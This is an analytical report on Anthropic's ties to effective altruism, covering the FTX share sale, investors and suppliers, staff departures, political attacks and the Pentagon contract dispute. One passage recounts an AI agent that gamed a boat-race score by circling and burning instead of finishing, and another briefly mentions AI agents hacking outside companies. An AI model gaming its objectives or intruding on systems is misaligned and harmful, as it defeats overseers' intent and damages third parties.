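The first round and Bankman-Fried's investment totaled $624 million, less than 0.5% of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October 2026, on Mowshowitz's count. But the early money mattered more than its share suggests, because it paid for research before Anthropic had a product. Without it, Amazon and Google might have had no Claude to back later.

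### What became of the FTX shares

Anthropic kept Bankman-Fried's $500 million when FTX failed in November 2022. The shares passed to the bankruptcy administrators, who had to sell FTX's assets to repay its customers. By early 2024, when they asked a court for permission to sell the shares, new share issues had reduced the holding to 7.84% of the company. They sold it in two lots that year for about $1.34 billion, some $840 million more than Bankman-Fried had paid. The buyers included the Ford Foundation, an investment vehicle linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund, and Jane Street, the trading firm that gave Bankman-Fried his first job.

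The sale price gives some idea of whether the scandal lowered the value of the shares. If 7.84% of Anthropic sold for $1.34 billion, the buyers valued the whole company at about $17.1 billion. Anthropic had been seeking new money at a valuation of around $18 billion the previous December, according to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*. So a seller who needed cash and held notorious shares got within about 5% of that valuation. The true discount may have been larger, since AI companies were gaining value during 2024 and the second lot sold later than the first.

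Estimates of what the estate would hold today vary widely because they treat dilution differently. Dilution lowers an owner's percentage when a company issues shares to other people. The owner keeps the same number of shares, so the sound method is to multiply that number by the current price. Basis Desk does this and gets $43.28 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17.

That figure must assume that each of the old shares now counts as ten, because 44.54 million shares at $97.17 come to only $4.3 billion. Amazon's terms suggest that this is right. Bankman-Fried paid about $11.23 for each old share, while Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon's notes from 2023 convert into shares at about $2.09. Anthropic's valuation had risen by then, so Amazon is very unlikely to have got shares at a fifth of the earlier price.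 If each old share became ten new ones, Bankman-Fried's price would be $1.12, a little over half of Amazon's.

| Assumption | Calculation | Value of the FTX stake |
|---|---|---|
| Same shares, offer price | 445.4 million × $83 | $37.0 billion |
| Same shares, first day's close | 445.4 million × $97.17 | $43.3 billion |
| Same shares, morning of 4 December | 445.4 million × $114.44 | $51.0 billion |
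| No dilution after 2024 | 7.84% × $1.5 trillion | $117.6 billion |
| No dilution at all | 13.56% × $1.5 trillion | $203.4 billion |

EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* uses the 2024 percentage and, according to its summary, leaves out later dilution. At the offer price, the 445.4 million shares would have been about 2.5% of the fully diluted company. Anthropic reached a $1.5 trillion valuation partly by selling new shares to pay for computing, so an early investor could not have kept 7.84% without investing much more.

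The estate, not Anthropic, bore the loss, whichever figure one uses. It sold for guaranteed cash and gave up the later gain, which went to the buyers.

### Whether FTX put later investors off

If the FTX fraud frightened investors, the effect should have been strongest in the months after November 2022. Anthropic's valuation rose only from $3.4 billion in 2021 to about $4 billion in the spring of 2023, which is a faint sign of such an effect. But investors had turned against technology companies in general during 2022, and Claude had barely gone on sale, so the slow rise can be explained without FTX.

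Amazon began buying Anthropic's convertible notes in the third quarter of 2023, less than a year after FTX went bankrupt and while the FTX estate was still a large shareholder in Anthropic. Blockworks quoted an FTX creditor who called Amazon's decision a "massive win" for the people FTX owed.

By September 2025, cautious institutions were investing too. Anthropic (2025) listed Fidelity, Blackstone, Baillie Gifford, a Goldman Sachs fund, funds affiliated with BlackRock and the Ontario Teachers' pension plan among the investors in a $13 billion round led by ICONIQ. GIC, which manages part of Singapore's reserves, joined that round and then led the $30 billion round of February 2026 with the investment firm Coatue (GIC, 2026). Such institutions check for reputational trouble before they invest, and they could easily have found that one of the early shareholders was a convicted fraudster.

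Sequoia Capital had more reason than most investors to avoid Anthropic, because it had backed FTX. In May 2026 it was one of four firms that led Anthropic's $65 billion round, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic by then.

A list of investors leaves out those who declined to invest. Some people surely did, and a few may have done so because of Bankman-Fried or effective altruism. But a refusal costs a company money only if it then has to accept a lower price, and a small discount would not show in valuations that rose so fast.

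### What investors do complain about

Anthropic's investors have complained, mainly about Dario Amodei. iFeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of a report by the technology publication *The Information*, in which one investor calls him more of a religious leader than a chief executive. Others said he wouldn't take advice even from experienced technology executives, including on serious threats such as the quarrel with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department's restrictions on the company's best models.

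The same report describes a private meeting with investors and advisers in early 2026. Someone suggested a publicity campaign about the good AI could do, such as in drug discovery, much as Microsoft and Facebook had promoted themselves in their best years. Amodei immediately refused, saying that humanity's survival was more at stake this time. That summer, Anthropic ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with bleak images, including a row of gravestones.

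The investors complained about Amodei's gloom and his refusal to listen. Those complaints fit the company's safety reputation and its specific refusals better than the EA label, although "religious leader" resembles the usual complaint that effective altruists behave like a sect. The investors had apparently kept their shares, and their complaints did not stop anyone from funding the company.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the reputation of Amodei, its chief executive, among the risks to investors, along with the Pentagon dispute and the possibility that AI could be catastrophic for humanity. Lawyers put nearly anything that might go wrong into such a list, because shareholders can sue over what it leaves out. The entry shows that the company thought his reputation could affect the business, but not that it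 already had.

### Hiring and retention

The movement helped Anthropic find staff. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, recommended jobs there to talented engineers, and prominent people in AI safety urged others to apply. These recommendations were useful to a start-up of 40 people competing with Google's salaries, and they reached candidates who already cared about the company's purpose.

Staff retention is easier to measure. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, reported in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one.

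These numbers rule out the idea that the association made good engineers avoid Anthropic, but they are much less useful for explaining why people came. DeepMind has weaker ties to effective altruism and kept its staff almost as well, so a company can evidently keep staff without a strong link to the movement. OpenAI's lower figure may be due as much to its own troubles, including the 2023 board crisis, as to anything Anthropic offered.

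Money is another motive. Anthropic's valuation more than tripled between early 2024 and March 2025, and an employee who left would usually have given up unvested shares. Company size could also explain part of the eight-to-one ratio, though probably not all of it. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both were equally willing to switch, three would move to Anthropic for each one who moved back, even if nobody preferred Anthropic.

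SignalFire did not ask anyone about effective altruism. Its data therefore cannot show whether an engineer who joined because Anthropic took AI risks seriously was an effective altruist, shared the worry without the philosophy, or thought the movement ridiculous. The figures also date from the spring of 2025, before the worst of the political hostility, so they cannot show whether that hostility later put recruits off.

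### Leaving because the company is not cautious enough

Some of the people who join for the safety reputation leave because they think Anthropic doesn't live up to it. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

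State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Coxon had joined Anthropic only that year because of its reputation for safety. He left the industry, accusing both employers of "gambling with our lives". He thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors pressed ahead.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He also said the risk from current models was low, but most headlines left that out.

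Anthropic's reputation attracted Coxon, but he also judged the company by it and decided within months that it had fallen short. A developer that never promised caution would not have lost him this way, though it might never have hired him. He left the industry, so no rival gained from his departure. Two prominent resignations don't show how often staff leave, and retention could still be as high as SignalFire measured.

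Hubinger's statement could still have embarrassed Anthropic in front of investors. State of AI pointed out that an alignment lead saying there is no plan is about the last thing a bank wants to hear while it prepares to sell a company's shares. The prospectus that followed was much milder. In Mowshowitz's reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly and presents Anthropic as much like a normal company as possible. Ten weeks after Hubinger's statement, investors paid $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had first proposed. If the statement lowered the price at all, strong demand more than made up for it.

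### The suppliers and their money

Anthropic depends on a small group of suppliers for chips and computing, which account for nearly all of the roughly $900 billion it has committed to spend (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Several suppliers are also shareholders. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the two largest relationships. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* pieces together others from documents the suppliers filed or published. Caproasia gives the sums that Nvidia and Microsoft promised in November 2025.

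| Partner | Money put into Anthropic | What Anthropic gets |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $18 billion | cloud computing, for at least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | about $33 billion, $10 billion of it in November 2026 | cloud computing, for at least $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Nvidia | up to $10 billion promised in November 2025; $10 billion of shares in November 2026 | chips |
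| Microsoft | up to $5 billion promised in November 2025; more shares in November 2026 | cloud computing and sales of Claude |
| AMD | $2.5 billion, with up to $2.5 billion more if it meets delivery targets | chips |
| Broadcom | about $1 billion; also guarantees $29 billion of debt behind chips that Anthropic leases | computing equipment |
| SpaceX | – | two clusters of data centres, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 |
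| CoreWeave | – | cloud computing, for a reported $6.8 billion over several years |
| TeraWulf | – | a 20-year lease on a 401-megawatt site in Kentucky |

Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC together bought $26 billion of shares privately when Anthropic went public. They paid the same price as the public for non-voting shares, which give them no say over the directors. Anyone seriously afraid of a repeat of OpenAI's 2023 crisis would have wanted a vote or a discount.

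Suppliers' investments in Anthropic are weaker evidence of confidence than they look, because much of the money comes back to the suppliers. Google put in $10 billion in November, for example, and Anthropic owes Google more than twelve times that for computing, whether or not it uses the capacity. Some of the money also wasn't new. According to Zinner, the Google and AMD purchases brought forward $12.5 billion of financing that the two companies had already promised conditionally. A supplier can therefore invest in Anthropic to secure its business without admiring the company.

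Lichtenberg reports that sales through the clouds of three partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44% between January and September 2026. All three sell their own models to the same customers, so they would have had good reason to promote those instead if they thought Anthropic's name put buyers off.

### Critics who signed anyway

In August 2026 iFeng noted that the chief executives of Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and Meta had all recently criticised Amodei, directly or indirectly. They complained that he held too much power, described AI's dangers too darkly, or exaggerated the risks of open models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's. Microsoft and Nvidia bought more of Anthropic three months later.

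Two of the four critics increased their stakes, so their disapproval of Anthropic's views evidently didn't stop them. Meta is a direct competitor, so its lack of a large investment means little. The complaints were also about Anthropic's safety positions and its influence. A partner that can overlook a current disagreement over regulation, which affects its own business, seems unlikely to be put off by a philosophical movement that has no effect on it.

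Elon Musk's companies are a harder test, because he competes with Anthropic and Amodei had publicly expressed wariness of him. SpaceX still agreed to rent Anthropic two clusters of data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. The rent is $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter, which is more than a fifth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The contract shows that Musk was willing to take Anthropic's money, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

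A deal was lost because of effective altruism if a supplier or investor was ready to sign, then withdrew and cited the movement as its reason. None of the companies in the table did that, since all of them signed. Smaller companies may have turned Anthropic down over the association without saying so, because firms rarely announce the contracts they reject. Refusing a deal out of dislike for the movement would also have been easier for them than for Nvidia or Google, which would have given up orders worth billions.

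A cloud supplier that disliked the association could also have acted on it after signing a contract. Anthropic's prospectus warns that cloud companies may put their own computing needs, or those of rivals they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. When capacity was short, a supplier could have served Anthropic last without explaining why. But the prospectus attributes this risk to competition, and a cloud company with its own models to run would have the same incentive if Anthropic had no connection to effective altruism.

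### Early money against later embarrassment

The embarrassment over FTX has lasted. Bankman-Fried is serving 25 years in prison, newspapers revisited his Anthropic stake when the company went public, and in September 2026 the conservative site Hot Air published *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026). Whether this embarrassment outweighs the early help depends on how much it was worth to Anthropic to have the money in 2021.

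Suppose, as a guess, that the next most willing investor would have paid half as much per share as Bankman-Fried did. To raise the same $500 million, Anthropic would have had to issue another 445 million of today's shares. At the offer price these would be worth about $37 billion, or 2.5% of the company, and the founders, the staff and the other early investors would have given that up. Later embarrassment would have to reduce the value of their remaining shares by about 2.5% to cancel the benefit. If someone else would have paid the full price, Bankman-Fried's money brought no benefit of this kind, and if nobody else would have invested at all, it may have saved the company.

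Most of this early benefit came from friendships and shared worries about AI. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried knew what the founders believed, and would presumably have invested even if no outsider had connected Anthropic with effective altruism. The help with recruiting depended more on the public link, because a careers charity has to recommend an employer openly. So the public association caused the embarrassment but probably brought in little of the early money.

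Even on that stricter comparison, the association seems to have done little harm with investors and suppliers. The FTX shares sold for nearly the going price, Sequoia invested after losing money on FTX, and two of Amodei's most prominent critics bought stock. The association probably helped with recruiting, though no one has measured its effect separately from pay, rising share values and the appeal of the work. Strom's readers were a different audience, few of whom sold chips or managed pension funds.

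## How have political opponents used the association?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, publicly attacked Anthropic without mentioning effective altruism. Eleven months later, a memo circulating in the White House listed Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built the movement. Over that year, opponents' complaints about Anthropic changed much less than the label they gave those complaints.

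### The October 2025 exchange

The quarrel started with a speech at a Berkeley conference by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who runs its policy work. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, compared people facing AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that this time the light shows real creatures. He recalled an OpenAI experiment in which a software agent, told to maximise its score in a boat race, drove in circles and kept setting its boat on fire because that earned more points than finishing. He also said that AI systems were starting to help build their successors. He made the mild proposals that companies should listen to the public and publish more data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving systems. But he added that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take for a plan.

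Sacks responded on 14 October, the day after Clark published the text. His post, quoted in Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025), accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it was shaping regulation to serve itself by burdening smaller rivals. He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

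Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI policy, brought effective altruism into the dispute. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Krishnan shared one of Sacks's posts and argued that the "EA and AI safety lobby" had long been allied with the left and was angry about its lost influence. He accused safety groups of using their influence in California to sneak in AI laws for the whole country. Krishnan was attacking a lobby, and Anthropic was drawn in mainly because Sacks had just made it the subject.

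After a Bloomberg column suggested that the administration was targeting Anthropic, Sacks denied it and pointed out that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* quotes him as saying that the company had chosen to present itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". According to a CNBC story reposted as *As Anthropic tries to maintain up with OpenAI*, his grievances included an insult to Trump, Amodei's newspaper articles and the company's hiring of former Biden officials.

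Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, made things worse for Anthropic on 20 October by calling it "one of the good guys". His venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Sacks called Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against the president and said his endorsement was all anyone needed to know. Elon Musk agreed. Sacks also said the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states. Sacks's first post had been about start-ups and regulation, but within a week the argument was about which party Anthropic was aligned with.

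### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei replied on 21 October without naming Sacks. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) listed Anthropic's government work, including a $200 million agreement with the Department of War, and quoted Vice President JD Vance approvingly. Amodei said the company had hired both Republicans and Democrats and had former senior Trump officials on an advisory council. He also addressed "woke AI", citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude less politically biased than most of its main competitors.

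He chose to answer the charges about party politics, start-ups and state laws. He didn't mention effective altruism, although Krishnan had raised it the week before. Perhaps he thought it a side issue or saw no advantage in bringing it up.

The charge of regulatory capture should be taken seriously because Anthropic supported regulation that its competitors did not. It was the only major developer to back California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepted that the staff's fears were real but thought the company hypocritical for building the technology anyway.

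A company can believe its warnings and still profit from them, so the terms of the law are better evidence than Anthropic's sincerity. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, an exemption that Anthropic supported and had proposed in an early form. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, fourteen times the threshold, so the law applied to Anthropic but not to the start-ups that Sacks said he was protecting. A weaker version of his charge is still plausible, because a developer that already publishes its safety rules has less to do under such a law than a large rival that doesn't. Anthropic may therefore have gained a little on companies its own size.

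### Biden's officials and an old Facebook post

The complaint about Anthropic's politics predated the October exchange. In late summer 2025, after the government approved Anthropic as an AI supplier to federal agencies, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* described the company as something like a network of Democratic insiders. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on Joe Biden's National Security Council, led Anthropic's national security policy. Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic aide in Biden's White House, ran its "beneficial deployments".

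The article also quoted an anonymous former Trump official, still close to the administration, who called Anthropic "a safe haven for Biden officials" and said it was "at the epicenter" of effective altruism. The former official wanted "very serious scrutiny" before any such company worked on national security. Trump's allies were therefore already using the label in connection with a government contract before Sacks's first post, although this speaker had left government and the approval stood.

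Sacks raised the hires again on 1 March 2026, when he replied to an old video about Biden's AI policy by writing that Biden's AI staff had gone straight to Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group, said the post had nearly 60 million views. Sacks was right that Anthropic had hired several of them. Amodei's answer was that every major AI company hires from recent administrations of both parties. That is reasonable, but he gave no numbers, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic leaned further towards Democrats than its rivals.

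Amodei's own words did more damage. Before the 2024 election he endorsed Kamala Harris, and in a Facebook post that he later deleted he compared Trump to a "feudal warlord". Sam Altman of OpenAI had once compared Trump to Hitler. Amodei had given Democrats about $214,000, and Altman had given $200,000 to Biden's 2024 campaign alone. But Altman then said publicly that watching Trump more carefully had changed his mind. Amodei praised some of Trump's policies but made no such announcement.

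The Facebook post and the hires would have angered the same people even if Amodei had never heard of effective altruism.

### What the donation counts include

The Washington Examiner's total of $174 million covers gifts to Democrats over several elections by Anthropic's chief executive, board members and investors. Amodei gave about an eighth of one per cent of that. Nearly all the rest came from wealthy people whose giving had little to do with the company. Reed Hastings, for example, had given Democrats more than $20 million before he joined Anthropic's board in May 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, gave $38 million to one group supporting Harris in 2024.

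The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published *The $43 Billion Machine* in 2026, before the November elections. The report puts political giving by "Effective Altruist megadonors" and the people behind Anthropic at more than $611 million, 99.8% of it to Democrats. That is three and a half times the Examiner's total, at least partly because it counts more people. Moskovitz accounts for $135 million. The report's other central donors are Hoffman, Hastings and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose bankrupt estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024.

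Hoffman and Hastings are well-known Democratic donors, but they aren't known as effective altruists. Hoffman's documented link to Anthropic is that his firm invested in it. By that standard the count should also include Stephen Schwarzman, whose firm, Blackstone, invested as well, and who has given Republicans tens of millions of dollars. If 99.8% of $611 million went to Democrats, only about $1.2 million went to anyone else. Adding $30 million from Schwarzman would lower the Democrats' share to

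$609.8 million ÷ $641 million ≈ 95%.

That is still very lopsided. Anthropic's early backers and leaders do favour Democrats, and a Republican official could see this without an exact figure. But the 99.8% depends on whom the group chose to count, and a good part of the total is ordinary Democratic donations that the report attributes to an effective-altruist network.

The $43 billion in the title needs even more care because it combines $5.9 billion already spent with $37.8 billion promised, much of it presumably under the founders' giving pledges. The spending includes charitable grants, some of them for global health. Political donations come to about 1.4% of the $43 billion.

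### From "regulatory capture" to "effective altruism"

In November 2025, Sacks shifted his criticism from Anthropic to its alleged allies, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective-altruist billionaires (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He returned to Anthropic in August 2026, when an investor on the podcast he co-hosts claimed to have heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called this "hubristic" and again accused Amodei of regulatory capture, according to Fortune (2026).

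Effective altruism itself became the main target in mid-September 2026. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of its under-secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, joined the criticism, and Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

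The timing of the department's post suggests that it was a response to calls for slower AI development, though *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) describes it as "seemingly unprompted". Amodei, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk had all just called for a slowdown, after AI agents hacked into outside companies. The administration opposed a slowdown, and effective altruists had spent years and a great deal of money on the concern behind those calls.

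The memo came about a week later. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a political adviser to Trump wrote it. Press reports have since called it a White House memo, but the adviser did not work there. The memo says effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", calls the Amodeis' ties to it "The Anthropic knot", and accuses the movement of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". It also brings up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without connecting any of them to Amodei. The mention of shrimp refers to a real debate among effective altruists about whether shrimp can suffer.

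Newspapers picked up the theme. The New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller wrote of an "AI Doomsday Cartel", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Zach Robinson, the former Anthropic trustee who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the same reporter that the attention had made people curious and the movement was "on an up". The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured voters about AI either. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and thinks anti-AI feeling grew after the attacks began.

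### Where the new wealth will go

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 made many of its staff rich, which gave critics a new subject. Shultz complains that these new millionaires are open effective altruists, secret ones, or "at least EA-curious", a description that could cover almost anyone who works there.

*Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026), in the British magazine UnHerd, reports that a former employee remembered an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his shares to charity. He said yes, unsure whether the job depended on his answer, and left before he received any shares. Stock's main objection is to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. She thinks it lets rich people persuade themselves that their own comfort serves the general good. Torres gives examples from before the sale, such as an effective-altruist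 charity's secret purchase of an Oxfordshire estate for about $18.5 million. *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026), in the conservative Townhall, attacks the movement on similar moral grounds.

From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that most of effective altruism's money goes back into the movement. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, mainly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. In Jacobin's view, much of the AI money supports conferences, think tanks and fellowships for people already in the movement. Robinson told eNCA that global health has received much more than AI for many years. Both could be right, because Robinson was describing the whole movement over a long period,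 while Jacobin was describing one funder in one year. But that funder is the movement's largest, and its recent grants fit Jacobin's account better.

Critics disagree about what the fortunes of Anthropic's founders and staff will fund. Bull Moose Project fears that tens of billions will go to groups that oppose Trump, while Jacobin expects the money to support a comfortable subculture. Anthropic can't control what its founders and staff do with their own shares, though it encourages gifts by matching them. The criticism came too late to affect the share sale, but it could matter later if Congress scrutinizes the foundations and their fellowships, as Bull Moose Project has urged.

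### The case that the network has real influence

The critics have a good case that effective altruism influences American AI policy, and their case doesn't depend on a conspiracy. A few donors fund much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher whom Sacks cites, traced more than $1 billion of this funding to a small group including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Figures from Jacobin, which is at the opposite end of politics from Sacks, make that total easy to believe.

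Bull Moose Project reports that fellowships funded by Coefficient Giving have placed sympathetic people in Senate offices, the Department of War, the State Department and elsewhere. It also says the network has begun to copy California's SB 53 in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee. If so, the network has impressive reach and is less left-wing than the report suggests, since Republicans dominate all five states.

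Other money goes into persuading the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups were signing up online creators to warn about the technology. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, describes political action committees, charities, research groups and campaigners pushing for a slowdown. Sympathizers accept part of this account. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told eNCA that the movement is now large enough that "it's actually really influencing the world".

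Sacks went further in November 2025 and said this money had created Americans' distrust of AI. He cited polls in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The comparison is weak evidence because the two countries differ in far more than their charitable grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers these donors talk about. Weiss-Blatt's map of the network includes hundreds of organisations that use similar language but don't necessarily coordinate.

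The claims of coordination are weakest when they involve Anthropic directly. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) links the company's allies to groups that warn about AI, but sharing a donor with a group doesn't give Anthropic control of it. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) argues that an effective-altruist network orchestrated the publicity around Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. Even Goertzel thinks Coxon's fears were heartfelt, and Coxon gave up shares that he would have received two months later. His accusations came shortly before Anthropic's share sale, and it is hard to see what the company gained from them.

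### A grievance or a name for others

| Speaker | Date | Stated ground | EA named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous former Trump official | late summer 2025 | Biden-era hires, donations, opposition to Trump's policies | Yes |
| David Sacks | 14 October 2025 | Regulatory capture, state laws | No |
| Sriram Krishnan | mid-October 2025 | A left-wing safety lobby using California to regulate the country | Yes |
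| David Sacks | later in October 2025 | "Woke AI", laws in Democratic states | No |
| David Sacks | November 2025 | Donors paying to make Americans fear AI | Yes |
| David Sacks | 1 March 2026 | Biden-era hires | No |
| Bull Moose Project | 2026, before the elections | Donations to Democrats, regulation, staff placed in government | Yes |
| David Sacks | August 2026 | Hubris, regulatory capture | Not in the reported remarks |
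| Department of War and Emil Michael | mid-September 2026 | Calls for slower AI development | Yes |
| Memo by a Trump adviser | late September 2026 | Fringe beliefs, AI "doom", the Amodeis' part in the movement | Yes |

Sacks was Anthropic's most persistent critic, but he apparently never used the effective-altruism label in the four attacks on the company itself listed here. He brought up effective altruism when discussing the donors behind the wider safety movement. Opponents began using the label heavily only when AI developers called for a slowdown, though Anthropic's ties to effective altruism had not changed that month. Even then, Trump allies told Curi and Caputo that Amodei was an easy target because of his politics and his focus on AI safety.

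Opponents mostly used effective altruism as a label for other grievances. Sacks could still have complained about SB 53, the Biden officials, the Facebook post and most of the donations without mentioning it. The association mattered more for his point about Bankman-Fried and for the memo's reference to shrimp, which both depended on it.

Some evidence suggests that the association mattered. The memo singled out Amodei although Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also called for a slowdown, and his history with effective altruism gave its author material to use against him that the author didn't have against the others. Curi and Caputo offer another explanation, which is that Amodei had already fallen out badly with the administration that year. His history and the falling-out probably both contributed.

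Anthropic also lost a possible meeting between Amodei and the president. Its staff asked about one some months before the memo, and White House officials advised against it because, as one of them put it, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. "Weird" might refer to effective altruism, to Amodei's manner or to his gloom about AI, which had irritated some of his own investors. But Amodei had met Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania in 2025 and said afterwards that they had a good conversation. He already had the same history with effective altruism then, so something else must have changed by 2026, most obviously his relations with the administration.

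## Why did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, and was effective altruism a cause?

Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration broke down over a contract. In the winter of 2025–26 the Department of War demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow two such uses. On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced on X that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk. In the same post he accused it of hiding behind "effective altruism". This is the clearest case of an official naming the movement while acting against Anthropic, so it is the best case for examining whether the association harmed the company.

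### From the first contracts to the ultimatum

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute and rests mostly on undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. A month later Anthropic agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

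Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these bans because it couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

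In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing using Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under-secretary who handled the negotiations. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

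On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In that part of his memorandum he promised "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In a speech at SpaceX the same month he said that the Pentagon's AI "will not be woke" (Angelo, 2026, *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic*). The order applied to all suppliers, but the talks with Anthropic had already stalled on this point and may have prompted it.

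By then the quarrel was public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against democratic governments abusing AI, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. Newspapers reported both sides' positions from unnamed sources, and Amodei and Michael each complained to the other about the publicity.

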